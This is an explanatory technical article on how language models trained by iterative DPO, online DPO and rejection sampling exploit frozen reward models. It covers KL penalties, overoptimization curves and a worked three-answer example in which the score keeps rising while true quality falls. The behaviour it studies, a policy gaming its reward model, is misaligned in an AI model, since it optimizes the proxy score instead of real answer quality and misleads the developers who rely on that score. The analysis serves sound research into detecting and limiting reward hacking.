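# Reward-model exploitation across rounds of iterative and online preference optimization

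## What are iterative and online preference optimization, and how can a model exploit its reward model?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons between answers. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the winner more probable. Developers usually apply it after pre-training on large amounts of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the simplest form, called offline, the comparisons come from a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Iterative and online preference optimization instead use comparisons between new answers generated by the model being trained. The iterative version generates these answers in a few large rounds, while the online version generates them at every training step or every few steps.

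People cannot judge new answers fast enough, so a reward model, a second neural network that gives each answer a numerical score, usually stands in for human raters. Its scores only estimate what people want. A language model that trains against them for long enough tends to drift towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as length, which is called reward-model exploitation. Repeated rounds complicate the problem because each round uses answers that the previous round has already shaped.

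### The policy, the reward model and the penalty

The policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, at first usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and its unit is the nat. At zero nats the two distributions are identical; at one nat, a typical answer from the policy is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The divergence can become very large. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite a training run from Anthropic's Claude project in which the average ratio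 exceeded $e^{25}$.

The reward model $r(x, y)$ learns from comparisons by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe for training a reward model. The developer starts from the SFT model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the network to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one.

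A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of answer it is judging. Dong and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters on a mixture of open datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. It was right 99.4% of the time on ordinary chat and 65.1% on the "Chat Hard" category, where guessing would give 50%. A policy trained against such a model has many mistakes it could learn to exploit.

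Hence the penalty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older approach, looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers $y$ from the policy. The second is a penalty of $\beta$ for each nat of distance between the policy and the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. RLHF usually maximizes this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

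The problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with every answer reweighted by its reward, and beta decides how sharply. Suppose one answer scores a single point more than another. With $\beta = 1$ its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of about 22,000. A smaller beta therefore permits a larger departure from the reference. (Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, at one point state the reverse, that a large beta lets the policy stray; the formula implies the opposite.)

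Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut to the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two policies:

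$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \text{average over all pairs of } -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction in $h$ measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference does, and the loss uses it for both the winner and the loser of each pair. Beta times $h$ works as an implicit reward. The loss falls when the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Once the policy has separated a pair by a wide margin, that pair has little further effect on training.

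When the policy and reference are identical, every fraction equals one and every pair gets the same weight of one half. If a developer replaces the reference with the latest policy between rounds, the weights return to one half, and training again pushes the policy toward preferences it had already learned.

### Three ways to run the loop

The DPO loss contains no separate reward model, but iterative DPO still needs a way to decide which of two fresh answers is the winner. Most iterative work uses a reward model for this, and the model being trained can exploit it.

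A round of iterative DPO starts with the current policy writing several answers to each prompt. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses eight. The reward model scores all eight, the highest-scoring answer becomes $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring $y_l$, and the developer trains the policy on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. The next round repeats this with the new policy. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) credits the method to Xu and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2024), among others, and finds that it consistently beats offline DPO, though it requires generating and labelling new answers each round.

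Recipes differ in which model they use as the reference. Fu and Xue describe the common choice, in which the policy at the end of one round becomes the reference for the next, and *AIPO* (2024) also updates both the policy and the reference. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of neural networks, uses the SFT model as the reference in the first round and the round-one model in the second. *PILAF* (2025) runs its comparison in the second round because its method of sampling answers makes a difference only where the policy and reference diverge, which suggests that it keeps the original reference. Recipes also differ in whether they continue from the latest policy. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tests iterative DPO both with each round continuing from the last and with each round restarting from the initial model.

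Online DPO shrinks the round to a single training step. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw a prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, have a judge compare them, take one gradient step on the DPO loss, and discard the pair. The SFT model remains the reference throughout. The judge is PaLM 2-L, a large language model given a written prompt. They query it with the answers in both orders and average the results to cancel any preference for whichever answer comes first. They avoided a reward model because it learns from answers that an earlier model wrote, and its training gives it no guidance on the answers that the policy writes later.

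Guo and colleagues' experiments also show the benefit of training on fresh answers. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept climbing. Human raters who compared the best model of each kind preferred the online one in 64% of cases and the offline one in 8%. Guo and colleagues used a different model, Gemini Pro, to measure the automatic win rates so that the policy would not get credit for fitting the preferences of the judge it had trained on.

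Researchers use these terms loosely. Dong and colleagues call their procedure "online iterative RLHF", although it collects answers in large batches and trains on everything gathered so far.

Rejection sampling is the simplest of the three. The policy writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best one as if it were a human-written example. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it as supervision by the best of K answers. The loss doesn't push the policy away from a losing answer and, in the plain version, doesn't include a reference policy. The number of samples limits how far the policy moves in a round. A policy that learned to imitate its own best-of-$n$ answers perfectly would move $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 1.2 nats for eight answers and 3.2 for sixty-four. Dong and colleagues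 note that Meta's Llama 2 combined rejection sampling with PPO, and that an iterated version is called RAFT. The term "rejection sampling" also covers RSO, a related but more selective method that, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, keeps each candidate with a probability that depends on its reward.

| | Iterative DPO | Online DPO | Multi-round rejection sampling |
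|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Usually the latest; sometimes the original | Always the latest | The latest or the original, depending on the recipe |
| Reference policy | Usually reset to the latest policy each round | Usually the SFT model throughout | None in the plain version |
| Reward model | Usually frozen | Frozen, or a prompted language model as judge | Frozen or retrained |
| Answers | Fresh each round; some recipes keep old pairs too | Fresh at every step or every few steps | Fresh each round; only the best stay |

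The reward-model row does not show a major choice, which is what each round inherits from earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies repeated rounds of PPO, where each round trains a new reward model on judgments of the latest answers. Its framework lets the experimenter carry over, blend or reset the preference data, the reward model and the starting policy independently. Separating these three is also useful for DPO, since published recipes often change several of them at once.

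In every procedure, beta, the learning rate, the number of training steps, and the number of answers the reward model selects from help determine how far a single round moves the policy. Together, these settings make up the per-round strength.

### When the score and the quality part ways

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. To check whether quality rises with it, researchers need a second score that the policy is not trained on. This gold score comes from a separate evaluator, usually a larger model, that stands in for true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger because human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully, and using a smaller proxy model reproduces this limitation.

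The proxy reward and the gold score normally rise together at first. Past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score levels off or falls, and training beyond that point is overoptimization. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course that an overoptimized policy really has become better at the proxy, on new prompts too; the fault lies in using the proxy as the measure.

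Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work borrows their design. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. For optimization, they used PPO, with no KL penalty in all but one set of experiments, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without training the policy.

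One prompt from their appendix illustrates exploitation: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model also rated it well. Among a hundred, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores on single questions fluctuate like this, and a regular pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

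That average follows a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the initial policy and the optimized one. The gold score, measured from zero at the start, is then approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ how fast the gains erode. Best-of-$n$ gives a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$. The reinforcement-learning curve bends over more slowly and peaks, by a little calculus, at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) and then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats), where it held. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small movements, as they acknowledge.

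Larger proxies have a smaller $b$, so the gold score declines later and more gently. Training the proxy on more data also helps. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score to the policy producing answers so unlike the reward model's training data that patterns learned from that data no longer hold. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy eventually produces answers far longer than any in that data, for which longer is no longer better. Noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy did. Exploitation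 in the broad sense can thus begin well before the gold score peaks, as a widening gap between two rising scores, and a later fall in the gold score is an unmistakable sign of it.

Reinforcement learning required a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence does not indicate the same amount of optimization across methods. A model trained with three rounds of rejection sampling and one trained with three rounds of DPO may therefore have been optimized by different amounts, even if their KL divergences are equal.

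Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. A penalty made the policy stop sooner, but it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, and the proxy reward there was higher, which widened the gap between the two. If this holds generally, beta controls how far the policy moves in a round but does not make moving a given distance any safer. But Gao, posting as leogao in a discussion of the paper, wrote that he was less confident in this result than in the others because it did not reproduce in some other settings, though he had seen it in other environments. PPO also has a built-in restraint on departure from a recent version of the policy, which appeared to cause less overoptimization than a penalty on distance from the original policy, though Gao and colleagues did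 not know why. Iterative DPO with a moving reference also penalizes departure from a recent policy, but the benefit may not transfer.

The curve seems to transfer to DPO, at least offline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of a gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

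As Gao and colleagues point out, all this work is limited because a gold model measures only departure from its own labels. If those labels differ from what people actually want, a policy can score perfectly on the gold model and still disappoint its users.

### Two explanations for a decline over rounds

One possible reason a policy improves for two rounds and gets worse in the third is that errors compound. Fu and Xue argue that if a round of iterative DPO learns a wrong preference, the resulting policy becomes the next reference, which carries the mistake into the next objective and amplifies it. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy writes longer answers after one round. In the next round the candidates are all long, the longest often wins, and the reference no longer pulls the policy towards brevity because it also writes long answers. Wolf and colleagues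 raise a related concern about starting from the latest policy, which may have picked up behaviour that later rounds cannot undo, or lost so much variety that its answers offer little to choose between.

The other explanation is that the total amount of optimization causes the exploitation, even if no errors pass from one round to the next. Three rounds apply more optimization than one, and a policy optimized far enough will pass the peak of Gao's curve regardless of the number of rounds. A single round with a smaller beta or more training steps would therefore have had the same result.

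Exploitation could grow across rounds because errors compound or because the total amount of optimization increases, and these explanations make different predictions. If errors compound, several short rounds should do more damage than one long round that moves the policy equally far by the same method, and restarting each round from the original policy should help even when the total amount of optimization stays the same. If only the total matters, the number of rounds should make no difference at equal distance, and the remedy is to weaken the rounds or stop earlier. Both explanations could be partly true. Adding an ordinary round cannot distinguish them, because it both builds on the previous result and adds more optimization.

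## What do repeated rounds add up to if the reward model never changes?

If the reward model stays frozen and every round solves its training problem exactly, repeated rounds produce the same policy as one stronger round, so the number of rounds has no effect of its own. The same algebra gives a rule for when the gold score starts to fall. Any separate effect of carrying results from one round to the next must come from the ways real training departs from this ideal.

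### Many weak rounds or one strong round

In the common form of iterative DPO, each round starts from the latest policy and also uses it as the reference. An exact round reweights that reference by the reward:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to" and leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The second round multiplies by the same factor again, and so does the third. After $K$ rounds,

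$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{K\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A single round from $\pi_0$ with $\beta/K$ in place of $\beta$ has the same solution. For example, four rounds at $\beta = 0.4$ end at the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for repeated rounds of weighted fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own answers with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. The rewards come from automatic checks of mathematics and code, but the algebra is the same for any fixed reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the same equivalence for RLHF with a reference that moves between rounds. In its experiments, however, moving the reference gave a higher true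 reward than lowering beta.

The ideal policy therefore depends on $t = K/\beta$, the total tilt towards the reward. If $\beta$ changes between rounds, $t$ is the sum of the $1/\beta$ values. If the reward changes, the rewards add up. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for models that answer questions about images, trained in three stages on increasingly hard data. The ideal policy after the third stage is the original policy multiplied by $\exp((r_1 + r_2 + r_3)/\beta)$.

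We can use that sum to examine Fu and Xue's argument that a moving reference amplifies mistakes. Suppose round $k$ effectively trains on $r + e_k$, where $e_k$ is an error peculiar to that round. The exponent after $K$ rounds is $(Kr + e_1 + \dots + e_K)/\beta$. An error from round one remains in this exponent at its original size. Errors from random sampling differ between rounds and partly cancel. The reward model's own bias is part of $r$, so it is added $K$ times and grows at the same rate as the legitimate signal. Amplification in Fu and Xue's sense requires an effect that this sum leaves out, such as an early mistake that changes which answers the next round samples.

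With a fixed reference, by contrast, the optimum is the same in every round. It is $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$ in online DPO as Guo and colleagues run it, where the SFT model remains the reference throughout. Shu and colleagues and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) both prove that this optimum is unique. The latter also shows that a policy falls short of the best objective value by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. More rounds can close that gap, but once it is closed, further rounds can't improve the objective. The optimum also doesn't depend on the intermediate policies, so an early mistake has no permanent effect. But a fixed reference only caps the total tilt at $1/\beta$, and if $\beta$ is too small, the policy can still pass the peak of the gold score on its way to the optimum.

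### When the gold score turns down

Write $\pi_t$ for the policy with total tilt $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for an average over its answers to one prompt. Its log-probabilities are

$$\log \pi_t(y) = \log \pi_0(y) + t\,r(y) - \log Z_t$$

As $t$ increases, $\log Z_t$ grows at a rate equal to the mean reward $\mathbb{E}_t[r]$. The log-probability of each answer therefore changes at the rate $r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]$: answers that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying this by the gold score $g(y)$ and averaging over the policy's answers gives

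$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[g\,(r - \mathbb{E}_t[r])\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

The gold score rises while the covariance is positive, meaning that answers with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher gold score, and falls once those answers tend to have a lower gold score and the covariance turns negative. The number of rounds enters the formula only through $t$.

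Shu and colleagues state the special case in which the proxy reward replaces the gold score. The result is the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. The proxy reward therefore can't fall along the ideal path, so a developer who watches only that score gets no warning.

The covariance is taken over the current policy's answers, so testing the reward model on the SFT model's answers measures it only at $t = 0$ and can't establish its sign later. The rule applies to each prompt separately, and the overall rate is the average across prompts. A reward model that merely gives higher scores to answers on easy prompts contributes nothing to this rate, because training only shifts probability between answers to the same prompt.

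The rule also supports Gao and colleagues' point that independent noise cannot make the gold score fall, because the covariance then equals the variance of the gold score, which is never negative. The gold score falls only if the errors are related to quality, so that among the answers the policy now favours, those the reward model scores higher tend to be worse.

The KL divergence from the starting policy grows at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$. Near the start it is therefore roughly proportional to $t^2$, while the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to $t$. Combining the two gives

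$$\text{gain in gold score} \;\approx\; \rho\,\sigma_g \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores under the starting policy and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the gold score. This is one reason to plot results against the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did.

### An example with three answers

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is poor, B is good, and C is a rare answer that exploits the reward model. Their starting probabilities are 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their gold scores are 0, 1 and −1. With a beta of 1, each exact round increases $t$ by one.

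| Rounds ($t$) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold score | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 1.37 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 1.70 | −0.45 | −0.40 | 3.07 |

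In the first round, the policy mostly moves from A to B, and both scores rise. By the third round, A has almost no probability left, and the remaining choice is between B and C, which the reward model ranks in the wrong order. The gold score peaks at about 0.37, between rounds one and two, where $t$ is 1.53 and the policy has moved 0.42 nats. A single round with a beta of 0.65 would end at this point, as would six rounds with a beta of 3.9.

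The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy falls sharply. Given two different answers drawn from the starting policy, the reward model picks the better one 94% of the time, because nearly every such pair consists of A and B. For answers drawn from the policy after two rounds, the figure is 49%, and after four rounds it is 2%. A reward model can therefore score well on the original policy's answers and still fail almost completely in later rounds.

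With a fixed reference and the same beta, the policy would approach the one in the $t = 1$ row and stay there, with a gold score of 0.33, no matter how many rounds followed. Four rounds with a moving reference bring the gold score to −0.45. At a fixed beta, moving the reference does this damage here by increasing the total tilt. A single round from the original policy with a beta of 0.25 would have the same effect.

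The ideal case can also produce a sudden decline after an apparently successful round, so such a decline is not, on its own, evidence that errors compound. For example, suppose the starting policy uses an exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit scores one point more than everything else. With a beta of 0.1, it makes up around 2% of answers after one exact round and 99.8% after two. A developer who read a few dozen answers after round one might easily see no examples of the exploit.

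### The same result for rejection sampling

Suppose a round of rejection sampling trains the policy to reproduce its own best-of-$n$ answers exactly. With $n = 4$, each answer from the new policy is equivalent to the best of four from the old one, so the best of four new answers is equivalent to the best of sixteen old ones. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that $M$ rounds of best-of-$n$ equal one round of best-of-$n^M$. Four rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-256.

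*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula for how far such a round moves the policy, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is an upper bound. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) notes that language models come very close to this bound because each answer has a low probability. The formula gives 0.64 nats for one round of best-of-4 and 4.55 nats for four rounds, about seven times as far. Judged by the reward model, the policy beats the original in 80% of comparisons after one round and 99.6% after four.

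Best-of-$n$ behaves somewhat differently from DPO because it uses only the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues show that, apart from a small correction for ties, it solves the usual KL-penalized problem with an answer's log rank among the original policy's answers as the reward. They conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit, since the logarithm lowers the reward for bad answers more than it raises the reward for excellent ones. In the three-answer example, the mean gold score rises from 0.19 to 0.53 after one round of best-of-4 and 0.68 after two, a much higher peak than DPO reaches, then falls to 0.05 and −0.85 over the next two rounds. Ranking delays the exploit here, but best-of-$n$ still selects C whenever it appears in the sample.

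### Where real training departs from the ideal

An exact round reweights every possible answer, whereas a real round trains only on the answers it samples. In the example, eight samples from the starting policy would miss C 92% of the time. If a round misses an answer, further training on the same sample cannot recover it. Shu and colleagues show that the loss on the training objective grows with the probability the ideal policy would have given to the missing answers. They treat this as a weakness, but it is a form of protection when the missing answer is an exploit. If C never appears, a single strong round with a beta of 0.25 ends with a gold score of 0.93 instead of −0.45.

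Later rounds remove that protection because they sample from a policy that already favours high-reward answers. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, refreshing the sampler between exact rounds always gives a better chance of finding a rare high-scoring answer, so several weak rounds can differ from one strong round. In the example, 32 samples from the starting policy include C 27% of the time, while four rounds of eight samples, each from the latest exact policy, include it 99.9% of the time.

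But the calculation exaggerates the difference, because it assumes that C's probability rises even on prompts where no earlier sample contained it. A neural network does generalize between prompts, so an exploit sampled on a few of them can become more common on the rest, but how much is an empirical question. The same generalization would also make the exploit easier to find in a single strong round. No number of rounds will produce an answer that has zero probability under the starting policy.

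A strong round also uses its samples inefficiently. In the weighted fine-tuning that Shu and colleagues study, a few rare answers can receive nearly all the weight. Moving directly from $t = 0$ to $t = 4$ in the example would make 1,000 samples about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones, whereas each of the four smaller steps would keep them as informative as roughly 640 to 780. Several weak rounds therefore follow the ideal path more closely, which is an advantage only as long as that path leads to better answers.

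Training usually stops before a round reaches its optimum. Shu and colleagues treat the gap between the actual policy and the exact optimum as drift, and in their bound on the total loss of reward, the drifts from each round add rather than multiply. The bound concerns the reward used in training, so it guarantees nothing about the gold score. Incomplete training often just makes a round weaker than its beta implies, so two runs with the same $K/\beta$ can end at very different distances from the starting policy, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps. The measured KL divergence is a better guide than $K/\beta$ to how far training has gone, but it doesn't show whether the drift went in a harmful direction.

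The exact DPO solution assumes random labels that follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins. Most iterative recipes depart further from this solution by using hard labels, which always make the higher-scoring answer the winner. Li, Yan and colleagues show that the gradient on such a pair vanishes only as the margin between the two implicit rewards goes to infinity, so the round has no finite optimum.

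If the reward model scores two answers one point apart, an exact round with random labels stops when their implicit rewards also differ by one point. A round with hard labels that continues until the model is 99% confident in the winner produces a difference of 4.6 points, equal to 4.6 exact rounds. Hard labels also discard the size of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 points, which may be only noise, pushes the policy in the same direction for as long as a gap of three points. Choosing the best and worst of several answers helps by making small gaps less common.

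With hard labels, even a fixed reference no longer guarantees that the policy stops at $t = 1/\beta$, because that optimum no longer exists. The policy keeps drifting, though more slowly as the pairs separate, and moving the reference brings the drift back to full speed. The beta in a published recipe is therefore a poor guide to the total tilt for hard labels, and the number of training steps may matter more.

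### A guarantee of convergence, but to what?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that iterative DPO gets closer to an optimal policy in every round. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with some underlying reward, and that each round exactly solves its problem with the previous policy as the reference. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, then

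$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_k) \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k)$$

The distance to $\pi^*$ shrinks by at least as much as the policy moved in that round. Expanding the divergence on the left gives one further term, the mean reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of the new policy, divided by $\beta$. If no policy has a higher mean reward than $\pi^*$, this term is never negative, so it can only bring the policy closer.

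Whether this condition holds depends on how $\pi^*$ is defined. Li, Zhang and colleagues define it as the policy proportional to $\exp(r)$, which does not maximize the mean reward. If training reached this policy, another round would tilt the policy further and move it away from $\pi^*$. In the three-answer example, a fifth round increases the distance to $\pi^*$ from 0.07 to 0.29 nats. The inequality holds when $\pi^*$ is the policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

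They also analyze SPIN, an iterative method with no reward model. SPIN treats answers from a fixed dataset as winners and the model's own answers as losers, so the model learns to imitate the dataset. In an exact round, the previous policy enters the new one as a factor raised to the power $1 - 1/\beta$, with $\beta \geq 1$, so the influence of early mistakes fades. The model stops changing once it matches the data. Iterative DPO with a moving reference instead keeps the previous policy at full weight, and with a frozen reward model it doesn't stop changing until it reaches the top-scoring answer. INPO, a related method that also penalizes distance from the original reference, reduces the previous policy's weight as SPIN does.

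Iterative DPO is thus guaranteed to approach whatever answer the source of the preferences ranks highest. If that source is a reward model, the policy approaches the answer the reward model scores highest, including any flaw that earned it that score. In the example, that answer is C, and the policy's distance to one that always answers C falls every round, from 4.61 nats to 2.95, 1.64, 0.78 and 0.33, while the mean gold score ends at −0.45.

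## Does quality stall or fall while the reward model's score keeps rising?

Sometimes quality falls, and sometimes it levels off or keeps improving until training ends. The clearest fall with a frozen reward model comes from an online DPO experiment published in 2026. The policy's rating from the judge used in training kept rising, while its rating from a larger judge dropped by 300 points. In 2024 tests on public benchmarks, quality had leveled off by the end of three rounds of iterative DPO. The outcome seems to depend largely on how good the judge is and how far training has moved the policy, although the 2026 experiment ran each setting only once.

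### A decline within a single round

Quality can fall without any repeated rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of beta, on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models were trained to summarize Reddit posts, using one pass over 92,000 comparisons. IPO penalizes any departure, in either direction, from a fixed margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected summaries. SLiC ignores a pair once the preferred summary leads by a set amount. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

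The win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The loosely constrained runs did best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the rest, while their KL divergence kept growing. Repeated training on the same examples can't be the cause, because the decline began before the policy had seen every comparison once.

At the same beta, the smallest model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones did, and its quality declined almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO. This fits the earlier point about hard labels, since IPO has a finite target and DPO does not.

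The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$, fitted the win rates about as well as their formula for reinforcement learning.

These methods have no separate reward model, so there is no proxy reward to compare with quality. The closest equivalent is how often the policy's implicit reward ranks a pair of answers correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate, and the training loss predicted it no better, so a developer tracking either one would not have noticed the decline.

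Offline training can go wrong partly because a fixed dataset contains no judgments of most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. If the reference policy gives those two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. It could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both almost none and put almost all the probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In real training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers often both fall, so other answers must become more probable. Some of this shift is useful, since the win rate at first rose as the preferred answers became less probable and declined only later.

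### Does judging fresh answers prevent the fall?

Online training closes part of this gap, because any answer that becomes common will soon be sampled and judged. In the summarization experiment by Guo and colleagues, the online policy overtook the offline one after about 4,000 steps. The pattern was the same under Gemini Pro, the independent judge, and PaLM 2-L, the judge used to train the policy, so the proxy and the independent measure rose together.

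Human raters also preferred online DPO on two other tasks. For helpfulness, they chose the online policy's answer 59% of the time and the offline policy's 20%. For harmlessness, the figures were 60% and 4%. IPO and SLiC gained about as much from fresh answers on the summarization task. Online DPO produced longer answers, which raters often favour, but they also scored higher than the other methods' answers of the same length.

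Fresh answers were not the only difference, however. The offline policy learned from human comparisons, and the online one from the verdicts of a model much larger than itself. Guo and colleagues repeated the online training with smaller judges, and most of the advantage disappeared:

| Judge that trained the online policy | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
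| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the policy) | 82% | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% |

Gemini Pro produced these figures. Human raters gave the policy trained with the smallest judge 3.41 out of 5, about the same as the 3.46 they gave offline DPO. Training with even a weak judge improved on the starting model, but training on fresh answers beat training on the human dataset only when the judge was strong.

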